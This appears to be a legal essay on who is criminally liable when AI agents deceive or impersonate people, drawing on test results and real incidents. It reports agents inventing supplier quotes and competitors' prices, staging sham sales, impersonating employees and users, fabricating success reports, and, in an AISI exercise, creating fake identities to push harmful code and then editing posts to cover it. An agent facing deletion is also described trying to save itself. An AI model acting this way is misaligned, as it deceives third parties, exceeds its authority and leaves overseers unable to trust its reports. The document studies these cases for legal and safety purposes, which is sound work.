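Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, created Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation* says the model was told to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017, well ahead of the models from Google and OpenAI. According to Inc., it also sent price quotes to a supplier, and Andon Labs says the quotes were entirely fabricated.

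Later versions did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had dropped its predecessors' deceptive tactics except price-fixing, which it did less often. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a newer model falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor was quoting less. Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

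These lies were about prices, not identity. Any human identities in the simulation came from its designers. In the version where several models compete, one of OpenAI's models traded as "Owen Johnson", a codename assigned by the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) likewise describes competitors that emailed one another under pseudonyms. A message signed "Owen Johnson" is therefore not evidence that a model decided to pass as a man.

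*CoffeeBench* (2026), by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG's Japanese audit firm, isolates the effect of pressure more clearly. Six agents ran the firms in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the model under test only to maximise net income. They then gave two competing roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, said that an agent that missed it would lose its role, and left the method to the agent. In all three runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as both roasters, the two sold each other the same quantity of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so that each could record the sale as revenue. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second roaster, the trade never happened, because Sonnet refused it.

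Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The experiment had only three runs per pairing, and it involved sham sales rather than false identities. Still, the researchers changed only the instructions, and the misconduct appeared or disappeared with those changes, so an operator's wording can matter even when it does not mention deception.

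An agent under pressure may still disclose that it is an AI. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an OpenClaw agent called Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card. They told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless its online mug shop made a sale by 9 a.m. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor to say that it was an AI facing deletion, but it sold nothing.

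### Given an ordinary job

Cass had already passed as a person without being under pressure. Fry told it to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It found the right address and filed a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's real name. The simplest explanation is that such letters normally come from constituents, and Cass was working for one. An assistant who signs a letter for an employer does much the same, but with permission. It is debatable whether Fry's request for a pothole report authorised a letter to a politician.

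In one of Andon Labs' two experiments in real businesses, an agent called Luna ran a San Francisco shop with one instruction, to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked directly, and Andon Labs identified this as behaviour that needed guardrails. Luna made no false statement about its identity, but applicants who heard a fluent voice in a phone interview had little reason to ask.

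Andon Labs signed the lease on a café in Stockholm and told an AI agent, Mona, to run it. Human baristas make the coffee while Mona manages the business (Brooks 2026, *The barista is human*). Within two weeks Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Of the incidents in ordinary business, this is the closest to test case 4, because the names belonged to real people other than the operator and the instruction did not call for deception. But the employees were connected to the business Mona was writing for, whereas the stranger in test case 4 has no such connection.

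Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. The sketch recalls the jeweller in *Donnelly*, who valued jewellery he could not have examined. But Mona also made mistakes that could not have benefited anybody. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The sketch may have been another case of an agent completing a task without the information it needed.

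Controlled experiments have produced the same pattern. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave eleven agents ordinary tasks and then interfered with their working environment, for example by making something they needed unavailable. All eleven showed some deception towards the user, though no user had encouraged it. An agent might report that a download had succeeded and hand over a file it had fabricated. The user might then pass the file to a bank or an employer, believing it was genuine.

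### Deception nobody foresaw

The best-documented case of an agent inventing people comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

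That agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change publicly, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

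AISI says the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* offers a less surprising explanation, that the agents did what was asked of them because the researchers were testing them on cyberattacks. Semafor is right that the goal was not neutral, as reporting a pothole is. But the task was to attack a simulated network, and nothing in it required an agent to win over a real volunteer by inventing colleagues. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity.

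The institute's choices contributed to this behaviour. Staff had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible by the intended route, which is close to accidentally telling it to win at any cost. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had what they needed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

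In an earlier test, which OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 told a worker hired online that it was not a robot. The agent in the AISI exercise created whole identities and used them against someone who had not agreed to any of it.

AISI could reconstruct the events because it had a record of every run, which outsiders usually lack. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that publicly attacked a software developer. The case shows how hard it can be to find out what an operator asked for, although the agent did not impersonate anyone. The operator eventually came forward, and the agent's instructions turned out to be a short character description in plain English, including a line about being a "god" and another about championing free speech. A commentator quoted on the blog called the configuration "very tame".

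The agent published its own account, which appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – Forensics and More Fallout*. It said the operator's advice to settle matters with the project's maintainers came only after the attack. A language model generated that statement, and investigators would need the message logs to check it.

### From simulations to live use

Experiments can show that a model is capable of a deception and which instructions make it more likely, but they are much worse at showing how often it will happen in practice. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on programming tasks and found that agents cheated 64.4% of the time. But the tasks were designed so that an agent could pass every test only by breaking the written rules, and the paper warns that the figure does not measure the general prevalence of misconduct.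 It also found that later versions were more likely to tell the user about the conflict, so a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation and act accordingly. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model worked out that it was not running a real vending machine. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might make up a supplier's quote because no real supplier will lose money, or behave better than usual because somebody is evaluating it. Even when its agent had open internet access, AISI could not say when the agent realised it was dealing with real people.

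Simulations also leave out most of what stops a deception in ordinary life, such as a bank asking for a document, a colleague recognising a name that should not be on an email, or a volunteer refusing to approve suspicious code. But they leave out the consequences too, such as a supplier complaining to the police or someone spending months clearing their name.

The live incidents have the opposite weakness, because there is no total to compare them with. Fry and Andon Labs ran their agents so they could publish what happened. AISI was not monitoring its exercise live, but its security staff noticed unusual network traffic and the institute then reviewed every run. An ordinary user whose agent signs up to a website in somebody else's name may never notice, and has little reason to make it public if they do.

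## The mental element when no person wrote the deception

An AI system cannot be a defendant, because only people, and bodies such as companies that the law treats as people, can commit crimes. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, takes this as settled, and the position is the same in India and the United States. When an AI system impersonates somebody, the prosecution must therefore find a person whose own state of mind satisfies the mental element of the offence.

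That person will usually be the operator, because developers rarely know about a particular deception. The operator's guilt depends on whether they ordered the deception, expected it, found out about it later or never knew.

No court appears to have tried anybody for an impersonation that an agent devised by itself. The nearest real incident, which Abbott and Sarch recount in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was an art project. A program called Random Darknet Shopper received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy an item from an online marketplace and have it sent to a Swiss gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the police seized the program and its purchases. They later returned everything except, apparently, the drug. The artists had chosen the marketplace, so they would have had difficulty claiming that the purchases surprised them. But the prosecutor accepted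 that possessing the Ecstasy was a reasonable way to provoke public debate, so no judge had to decide what the artists had intended.

### Deception that the operator ordered

If the operator in test case 4 had told the agent to open an account as the stranger, the agent's independence would make little difference. Under the rule of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through an innocent person or thing counts as having committed it personally. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the sixteenth-century case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison, ate part of the apple and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child.

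Lawyers developed the rule for human go-betweens, and prosecutors barely need it for software. They can treat software as a tool, like a killer's timed bomb. An AI agent chooses its own words and steps, but an operator who ordered the impersonation intended everything about it that matters to the offence. That operator commits fraud in England, if they were seeking money or property, and cheating by personation in India, just as if they had carried out the deception themselves. The rule fits less well with Indian forgery law, which distinguishes making a false document from causing one to be made.

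Krook treats a user who orders an AI agent to commit a crime as an accessory or a conspirator. Innocent agency is the sounder route in English law, because an accessory normally needs another person's crime to assist and a conspirator needs another person to agree with, and an AI agent is not a person. Krook also relies on older cases in which a person who foresaw that an accomplice might commit a further crime was guilty of that crime too. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. If an operator orders an AI agent to open an account in a stranger's name and it also empties the stranger's savings, the operator is therefore not guilty of the theft just because they foresaw that it might happen.

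Agents can also recruit people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire humans for errands such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. An agent that needs a live face for a bank's video check could pay somebody to sit in front of the camera. If the helper believes this is a software test, the helper is as innocent as Saunders's wife. A helper who knows that the account is for somebody else may commit fraud, whatever the operator knew, and in test case 4 that helper could be the only guilty person.

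### Deception that the operator expected

More often, an operator gives an agent a goal and accepts that it may cut corners. An operator who orders an agent to win by any means, as in the simulated businesses, may realise that it could impersonate someone without being told to.

A person who knowingly and unreasonably runs such a risk is reckless. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions and abandoned an earlier test under which people could be reckless if they overlooked a risk that would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. An operator who never considered that an agent might use somebody else's identity is therefore not reckless, even if the risk would be obvious to an expert.

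In English fraud law, it is enough for the defendant to know that a representation "might be" untrue or misleading, but the Court of Appeal held in *R v Augunas* (2013) that the defendant must actually have realised this. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have realised it, or that the defendant had good reason to make enquiries. But someone who deliberately ignores obvious doubts does know that the representation might be untrue.

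On its own, that wording would cover a great many operators, because anyone who follows the news knows that AI systems sometimes write things that are false. The requirement of dishonesty narrows the offence. Jurors are unlikely to think it dishonest to let an agent book a holiday knowing that it may get a detail wrong, but they may well think it dishonest to tell an agent to get a loan by any means after watching it invent an applicant the day before.

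The prosecution must also prove that the operator intended to gain or cause loss by means of the false representation. A person can intend something as a fallback, so an operator who wrote "do whatever it takes" could have this intent even if they hoped the agent would succeed honestly. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over the keys had the intent to kill that the statute required. English courts have also accepted conditional intentions, for example in conspiracy. An operator therefore intended the lie if they had decided that lying was acceptable if honesty failed, but not if they saw a small risk of lying and hoped it would not happen.

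It is less clear that the operator "makes" a representation that an agent composes. The Fraud Act expressly provides for false representations made to machines but not for those that machines generate. Contract law has faced a similar question. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs had done. English criminal law has no such statute. A court could easily treat a message as the operator's if the operator sent the agent to speak to a bank, but less easily if the operator had no idea that the agent would approach one.

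Most American offences require the defendant to act "knowingly". Just Security explains that this means the defendant must be aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, but need not know the law. Courts also accept wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

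An operator who switches off an agent's activity log, or tells it "get me the account and don't tell me how", has taken a deliberate step to avoid knowledge, but one who simply never reads the log has not. People use agents so that they don't have to follow each step, so failing to look is normal behaviour and poor evidence of a guilty mind. Wilful blindness also requires a belief that the deception is highly probable. Somebody who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that an agent will use a stranger's details may be reckless but is not wilfully blind.

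### Offences that require intention

Several of the offences that might apply to an agent's impersonation are not satisfied by recklessness.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Is knowingly taking a risk enough? |
|---|---|---|
| England, forgery | Must intend somebody to accept the false instrument as genuine | No |
| England, using a false instrument | Must know or believe it is false and intend somebody to accept it | No |
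| India, cheating by personation | Must induce the victim dishonestly, fraudulently or intentionally | Probably not |
| US, aggravated identity theft | Must know that the data belong to a real person | No, unless it amounts to wilful blindness |
| US, wire fraud | Must intend to defraud | Sometimes, because several appeals courts accept reckless indifference to the truth |
| England, fraud by false representation | Must know the statement is or might be untrue, be dishonest, and intend gain or loss | Yes for the untruth, no for the gain or loss |
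| Canada, passing on identity information | Must know, or be reckless about, its use in certain crimes | Yes |
| England, misleading investors | Must know the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about it | Yes |

Suppose the agent in test case 4 generates a passport in the stranger's name to open a bank account, and the operator had suspected it might do something like this. The image may be a false instrument, but a forgery charge against the operator would fail because the operator did not intend anybody to accept it as genuine. The operator could still be guilty of fraud if they were dishonest and wanted money from the account.

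If the agent opens a dating profile instead, nobody is seeking money or property, so the fraud offence does not apply either. England has no general personation offence, and neither India's personation offence nor England's false communications offence is likely to cover an operator who only suspected the deception. The gap is therefore widest when an agent harms the person it imitates and nobody loses money.

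### Deception that the operator discovered

A guilty act and a guilty mind must normally exist at the same time. If the agent opens the account on Monday and the operator finds out on Tuesday, that knowledge comes too late to make Monday's application a fraud. The prosecution must rely on something the operator did, or wrongly failed to do, from Tuesday onwards.

An operator who discovers the deception and then uses the account has the required mental element, because every payment or message in the stranger's name is a new false representation that the operator knows is false. Possession offences can also apply, because possession continues after the discovery. An operator who keeps the stranger's photographs or a generated passport for use in a fraud is guilty under section 6 of the Fraud Act, and the American and Canadian possession offences work in a similar way.

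An operator who does nothing is harder to convict, but English courts have sometimes held that a representation continues until somebody corrects it. In *DPP v Ray* (1974), a student ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating it, and ran off when the waiter left the room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction by three votes to two, because by staying at the table he had continued to represent that he would pay. In *R v Rai* (2000), a man persuaded a council to install a bathroom for his elderly mother. She died before the work began, and he let the council build it without telling them. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for obtaining the work by deception.

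A prosecutor could argue that the operator is in the same position as Ray and Rai, because the bank relies on the stranger's identity while the account is open. But Ray and Rai made the original representations themselves, and each then took a benefit he could have refused. The operator made no application and may want nothing from the account, and an operator who does nothing out of embarrassment does not commit fraud.

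A person can also commit fraud by dishonestly failing to disclose information, but only if they have a legal duty to disclose it. Such duties can arise from contracts and relationships of trust, and the operator may have neither with the bank, whose records show the stranger as its customer. The prosecution might turn to *R v Miller* (1983). Miller fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had started the danger himself and then did nothing about it. The operator also started the danger, by setting the agent running. But the damage, an essential element of arson, continued while Miller slept next door. *Miller* therefore helps the prosecution only if the representation, the equivalent element of fraud by false representation, was also still continuing.

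Indian law is slightly broader, because an explanation to the cheating offence makes dishonestly concealing facts a deception. The victim must still do something as a result. If the bank later grants an overdraft on the account, the operator's silence may be part of the offence, provided it was dishonest.

An operator who learns that an agent has impersonated a stranger, and leaves it running with the same goal, can no longer claim that a second impersonation was unexpected.

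Proving discovery may be difficult. An agent can report every step in a message its operator never opens, and an unread message gives nobody knowledge. The agent may also report wrongly, as agents did when researchers secretly disrupted their tasks. Records showing that the operator opened the message, or asked a question about the new account, would be much stronger evidence than the report alone.

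Singapore has considered an offence that would fit the passive operator well. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) sets out two draft offences that the Penal Code Review Committee proposed in 2018. One applies when a computer program produces output likely to cause injury to any person or annoyance to the public. A person with lawful authority to stop the program who "knowingly omits to take reasonable steps" to prevent the harm could go to prison for up to a year. The Penal Code's definition of injury includes harm to reputation and property, so an account in a stranger's name could qualify.

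This proposal avoids most of the problems in *Ray* and *Miller*, because it creates the missing duty and does not require that anyone made a representation. The operator must also know about the harm, so the offence punishes a conscious choice. The proposal's weakness is that it does not define "reasonable steps". Closing the account would surely be enough, but it is less clear whether the operator must also tell the stranger or stop using the agent. The committee thought legislation premature, partly because no other country had specific rules on criminal liability for AI and because it worried about Singapore's ability to attract AI companies.

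### Deception that the operator never discovered

The Law Commission's main criminal example concerns section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. Under that section, a person commits an offence by knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement if they intend it to induce somebody to enter into an investment agreement or are reckless about whether it will. The Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that it wins more agreements by making false claims about the company's products. No employee checks the messages, so nobody discovers the false claims in time.

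The Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the company "made" the statements. Even so, proving knowledge would be difficult, because the company knew that the system was sending messages but not what any particular message contained. A case based on recklessness may also fail, because the company might not have foreseen that the system would lie, or might have thought it so unlikely, after careful development and training, that the risk seemed reasonable. Investors would then have lost money through false statements for which nobody was criminally liable.

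The argument about recklessness is weaker now than when the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies have since had public warning, from tests in simulated businesses, that such systems may lie. A company that now gives a system a sales target and checks nothing will find it difficult to claim it was unaware of the risk of false claims. But the prosecution must still prove that somebody whose knowledge counts as the company's was aware of the risk, not just that they should have been. If the company tested the system and sampled its messages, a jury could also conclude that the remaining risk was reasonable to take.

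The operator in test case 4 has a better defence than the company. The operator may know that agents sometimes say false things, but someone who asked for help finding a cheaper phone contract has little reason to think that an agent might take a stranger's name and photographs. If that possibility never occurred to the operator, there was no knowledge, wilful blindness or recklessness, and none of the offences in the table is made out.

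American lawyers have reached a similar conclusion. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, imagine a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the government and instructs it to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent decides that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts using billing codes for more expensive treatment. Healthcare fraud requires the defendant to act "knowingly and willfully", but the staff were at worst careless.

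The instruction to obey the law is useful evidence for the hospital, but it does not always help the defence, because it shows that somebody thought about lawbreaking and could support an argument that they foresaw it. In the CoffeeBench experiment, a sentence forbidding fraud stopped the sham trades, so including one is a reasonable precaution. But an operator who includes one and then ignores signs that the agent is disobeying it is in a worse position than one who never considered lawbreaking.

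American prosecutors could not easily avoid the problem by holding operators responsible for whatever their agents do. Peterson and Nolette cite decisions holding that the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids imprisoning people for acts they did not commit, direct, assist or know about. One federal appeals court required "some form of personal blameworthiness".

Recent federal policy does not address this situation either. A June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register, tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the identity-fraud, computer-crime and wire-fraud statutes against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that the order creates no new offences. It is aimed at people who use agents to commit crimes, which the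 operator in test case 4 did not do.

It does not follow that the law needs to change. The Law Commission points out that the law already leaves some harms without a remedy and makes only some conduct criminal. The question is whether a particular gap defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. If a human assistant secretly used a stranger's identity, the assistant could go to prison, but nobody would prosecute an employer who knew nothing about it. If software did the same thing, the employer's position would not change, but there would be no assistant to prosecute.

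How much that matters depends on the purpose of a conviction. An operator who could not have foreseen the impersonation does not deserve punishment, and punishing them would not deter others who could not foresee it either. The case for liability is stronger where the operator could have foreseen the impersonation but did not consider it, because the prospect of a penalty may make people consider the risk. The stranger mainly needs the account closed and their records corrected, which a conviction does not do.

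### When the operator is a company

Many operators are companies, which have no minds, so English law attributes a person's state of mind to them. The traditional rule counts only the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company usually means its most senior directors. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added a wider rule for economic crimes such as fraud, under which the company is guilty if a senior manager commits the crime while acting within the scope of their authority. The Bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as introduced in 2025, extended that rule to all offences.

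In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that a much more junior employee commits at work, partly to benefit the company. In 2010 the Supreme Court of India held that prosecutors could charge a company with cheating on the basis of the intentions of those who control it. All these rules attribute a person's guilty mind to the company, but in the Law Commission's investor example, and in the hospital, no person has one. Peterson and Nolette add that even if a court were willing to treat the agent as an employee, it might be impossible to establish what the agent "intended", because its decision-making is largely opaque.

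The newest English offence still requires a person to commit a fraud. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of failing to prevent fraud if a person associated with it commits a fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. The prosecution does not have to show that any manager knew. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. The fine is unlimited. "Large" means meeting at least two of these conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

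Associated persons include employees, subsidiaries, agents and others who perform services for the organisation. "Agent" here means a person, so it does not cover an AI agent, even though an AI agent performs services in the everyday sense. The offence also applies only if the associated person has committed fraud, and software cannot be dishonest or intend a gain. If no employee or contractor is guilty, the organisation has not failed to prevent a fraud, because in law there was no fraud.

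The offence still matters when somebody suspected the truth. Suppose a sales manager sets up an AI agent to contact customers, realises that it may pose as a real adviser whom they trust, and lets it continue because sales are rising. The manager knows that the agent's representations might be untrue, and may well be acting dishonestly. If a jury convicts the manager of fraud, or is sure that the manager committed it, the company must show that its procedures were reasonable. Procedures that covered human sales staff but not AI agents might not be reasonable.

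The offence does not cover forgery, which is not on the statute's list of underlying crimes. It also excludes small companies and individuals, so it would not apply to a student like Jack Luo, whose agent made him a dating profile. Parliament could extend it to deceptions by an organisation's software, but it would first have to say which deceptions count, because dishonesty separates fraud from a mistake.

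### Judging operators by what they should have done

Ayres and Balkin propose that, because AI programs have no intentions, judges should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence or a civil claim requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would instead hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care. Otherwise, they argue, a person could reduce their legal duties by replacing a human agent with a machine.

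They abandon subjective tests because such tests exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for threats knew others could see the messages as threatening, or at least recklessly disregarded that risk. Without this requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. That concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself.

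This approach works better for civil law than for criminal law. Ayres and Balkin develop their argument through defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is damages. In a criminal court the defendant is the operator, who can be imprisoned and may be deterred from using agents lawfully. Their standard would also bring back something close to the test the House of Lords abandoned in *R v G*, under which a person could be guilty of serious crimes by failing to notice a risk. In test case 4, the standard would be a good basis for making a careless operator compensate the stranger, but a poor basis for convicting the operator of forgery.

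On civil liability, Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) also argues that an agent's autonomy should not, by itself, create a responsibility gap, according to the summary in Lee, Ryan and colleagues' *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026). A stranger who sues needs to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities and, in negligence, does not need to prove that the operator knew anything.

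A legislature could instead create less serious offences based on carelessness. The Singapore committee's other draft offence would punish anyone who makes, alters or uses a computer program so rashly or negligently that it is likely to cause injury, even if no injury follows. The Singapore Academy of Law thought such offences would help identify who was responsible, but worried that they did not specify how careful people must be. It suggested confining them to high-risk uses or stating the duties more precisely. An operator in test case 4 would want to know in advance whether a spending limit and an instruction not to use other people's names were enough.

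Abbott and Sarch object more strongly to a broad offence for developers. They argue that if it were a crime to build a system that could foreseeably cause some kind of serious harm, most of the early developers of the internet would have been guilty.

The Academy also considers a duty like that of employers under workplace safety law, who must take all reasonably practicable measures to avoid harm. Prosecutors would have to show only that the precautions were inadequate, not exactly why an agent impersonated somebody. Once the prosecution has made a basic case, defendants bear the heavy burden of showing that they did everything reasonably practicable. The Academy would reserve the duty for exceptional situations with a risk of serious harm, which probably excludes most accounts opened in a stranger's name.

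Krook would go further and make users strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. He would also make it an offence to deliberately bypass an agent's safeguards. That offence would punish a person's own choice, but it needs an exception for testing, since AISI switched off the developers' filters to find out what its agents could do. Strict liability removes the need to prove the user's state of mind, but it would also convict users who took every sensible precaution.

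In limited cases, American law already holds company officers criminally liable for violations they took no part in. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rodents had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He was not there, but he had the authority to prevent the problem. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could extend this doctrine to agents. The doctrine works partly because the federal food law offences it covers are misdemeanours. It would be much harder to justify for identity theft that carries a mandatory two years in prison.

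### Punishing the agent or naming a responsible person

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, has argued since 2010 that courts could convict AI systems themselves. Abbott and Sarch quote his view that "there is no substantive legal difference" between punishing a corporation and punishing an AI system. Courts have convicted companies, which also have no minds, for more than a century.

Abbott and Sarch define a "Hard AI Crime" as one that a machine in effect commits without any identifiable person being criminally to blame. In their example, a program meant to buy class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions to buy radioactive material, and students die. Innocent agency does not apply because nobody intended or foresaw the harm. Abbott and Sarch think convicting the program could express society's condemnation and encourage developers to be more careful.

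They nevertheless reject the proposal. Courts would have to invent a way to decide what an AI system intended, and people might come to expect human standards of behaviour from machines. A system with legal duties might also gradually acquire rights. The comparison with companies is weaker than Hallevy suggests, because a company's conviction loses its shareholders money and damages its managers' reputations. If a court ordered the agent in test case 4 deleted, the operator could install another copy in a few minutes.

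Their preferred solution is a "Responsible Person", whom the law would identify in advance and give a duty to supervise the system. Negligently or recklessly failing in that duty would be an offence, so the person would be punished for their own conduct. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, and then the user if nobody can identify a developer.

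This rule is awkward to apply to test case 4. An operator may download a free agent program written by a volunteer, connect it to a commercial language model and run it on their own computer. The responsible party could then be the program's owner, who may be the operator, or the company that sells the model. Both answers are defensible, but the rule is meant to give a single answer. Self-driving cars are easier because Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires one company to answer for each authorised system, and a regulator checks the system before it goes on the road. General-purpose agents have no comparable approval process in which someone could accept responsibility.

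A related idea is to give AI systems legal personality, which could include the ability to own assets and be sued. The Law Commission lists arguments for it, such as filling liability gaps and giving the systems an incentive to avoid liability. However, developers might use such systems to avoid liability themselves, and a system without money could not compensate anybody. The Commission doubts that current systems are advanced enough. The Singapore Academy of Law rejected the idea because criminal law exists to influence human behaviour.

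These objections are strong when an agent has an operator. They are weaker when an autonomous agent may have no human operator, a situation that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises. If such an agent impersonated somebody, there might be nobody to hold to any standard of care. Even then, Abbott and Sarch's order of responsibility would usually lead to a developer, and the compensation fund they also suggest would do more for the stranger than convicting a program.

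Another approach is to make the deception less likely. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Whenever this worked, courts would not need to look for a guilty mind. It would also give them a fairly clear test of an operator's conduct, since deliberately removing the safeguard would be good evidence of what the operator expected.

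But an agent has to know what the law is. Peterson and Nolette imagine a trading firm that tells its agent to obey securities law. Unknown to the firm, somebody had programmed the agent with federal statutes from before 2010. Congress expressly banned "spoofing", placing orders that one intends to cancel, in that year. The agent therefore concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. An agent deciding whether it may sign a letter for its operator, or use a photograph it found online, would face questions that this body of law has not yet settled for people.

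## What gets reported, charged and convicted

The criminal cases so far involve people accused of deliberate deception, not operators whose AI agents deceived unprompted. The table lists twelve cases involving AI or similar image software in which police or prosecutors have named an offence.

| Case | Country | Deception | Offence charged, or cited on arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez | United States | Cloned voice of a streamer | Aggravated identity theft, money laundering | Guilty plea, 47 months |
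| Nazarenko (OnlyFake) | United States | Generated pictures of identity documents | Conspiracy to commit identification-document fraud | Guilty plea, about a year already served |
| Kramer | United States | Cloned voice of Joe Biden | Voter suppression, impersonating a candidate | Jury acquittal |
| Darien | United States | Fake recording of a school principal | Theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness, disrupting school activities | Alford plea to the last charge, four months |
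| Kozhikode call | India | Friend's face and voice on a video call | Cheating, identity theft, cheating by personation | Four arrests, no reported verdict |
| Mandanna video | India | Actor's face on another woman's body | Forgery, forgery to harm reputation, identity theft, violation of privacy | One arrest, no reported verdict |
| Loan gang | Hong Kong | Face swaps in lenders' checks | Conspiracy to defraud | Nine arrests |
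| Hung Hom ring | Hong Kong | Deepfakes in romance scams | Conspiracy to defraud, among others | 27 arrests |
| Kowloon Bay ring | Hong Kong | Deepfakes in romance scams | Conspiracy to defraud, money laundering | 14 people charged, case pending |
| Quzhou group | China | Animated photographs in Alipay's face check | Infringing personal information | Convictions |
| Shanghai pair | China | Animated photographs in a tax authority's face check | Invoice fraud | Two people charged |
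| Huang | Taiwan | Synthetic media in a fraud | Fraud using synthetic media | Conviction, 16 months |

Fraud is the most common charge, appearing in six of the twelve cases, counting cheating in India and conspiracy to defraud in Hong Kong. Sanchez's identity-theft conviction almost certainly rested on a wire fraud too. Nazarenko's offence has "fraud" in its name but concerns false documents. Identity theft or misuse of personal information appears in four cases, and ordinary forgery only in the Mandanna case.

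Three of the four American cases ended in pleas and the fourth in an acquittal for which the jury gave no reasons, so none produced an appeal ruling on whether an older offence covers synthetic media. Six more cases had reached only arrest or charge when the press last reported on them. The remaining cases, in Quzhou and Taiwan, ended in convictions, but the Quzhou verdict depended on how the group had obtained the photographs, and Taiwan's legislature had written the method into the offence.

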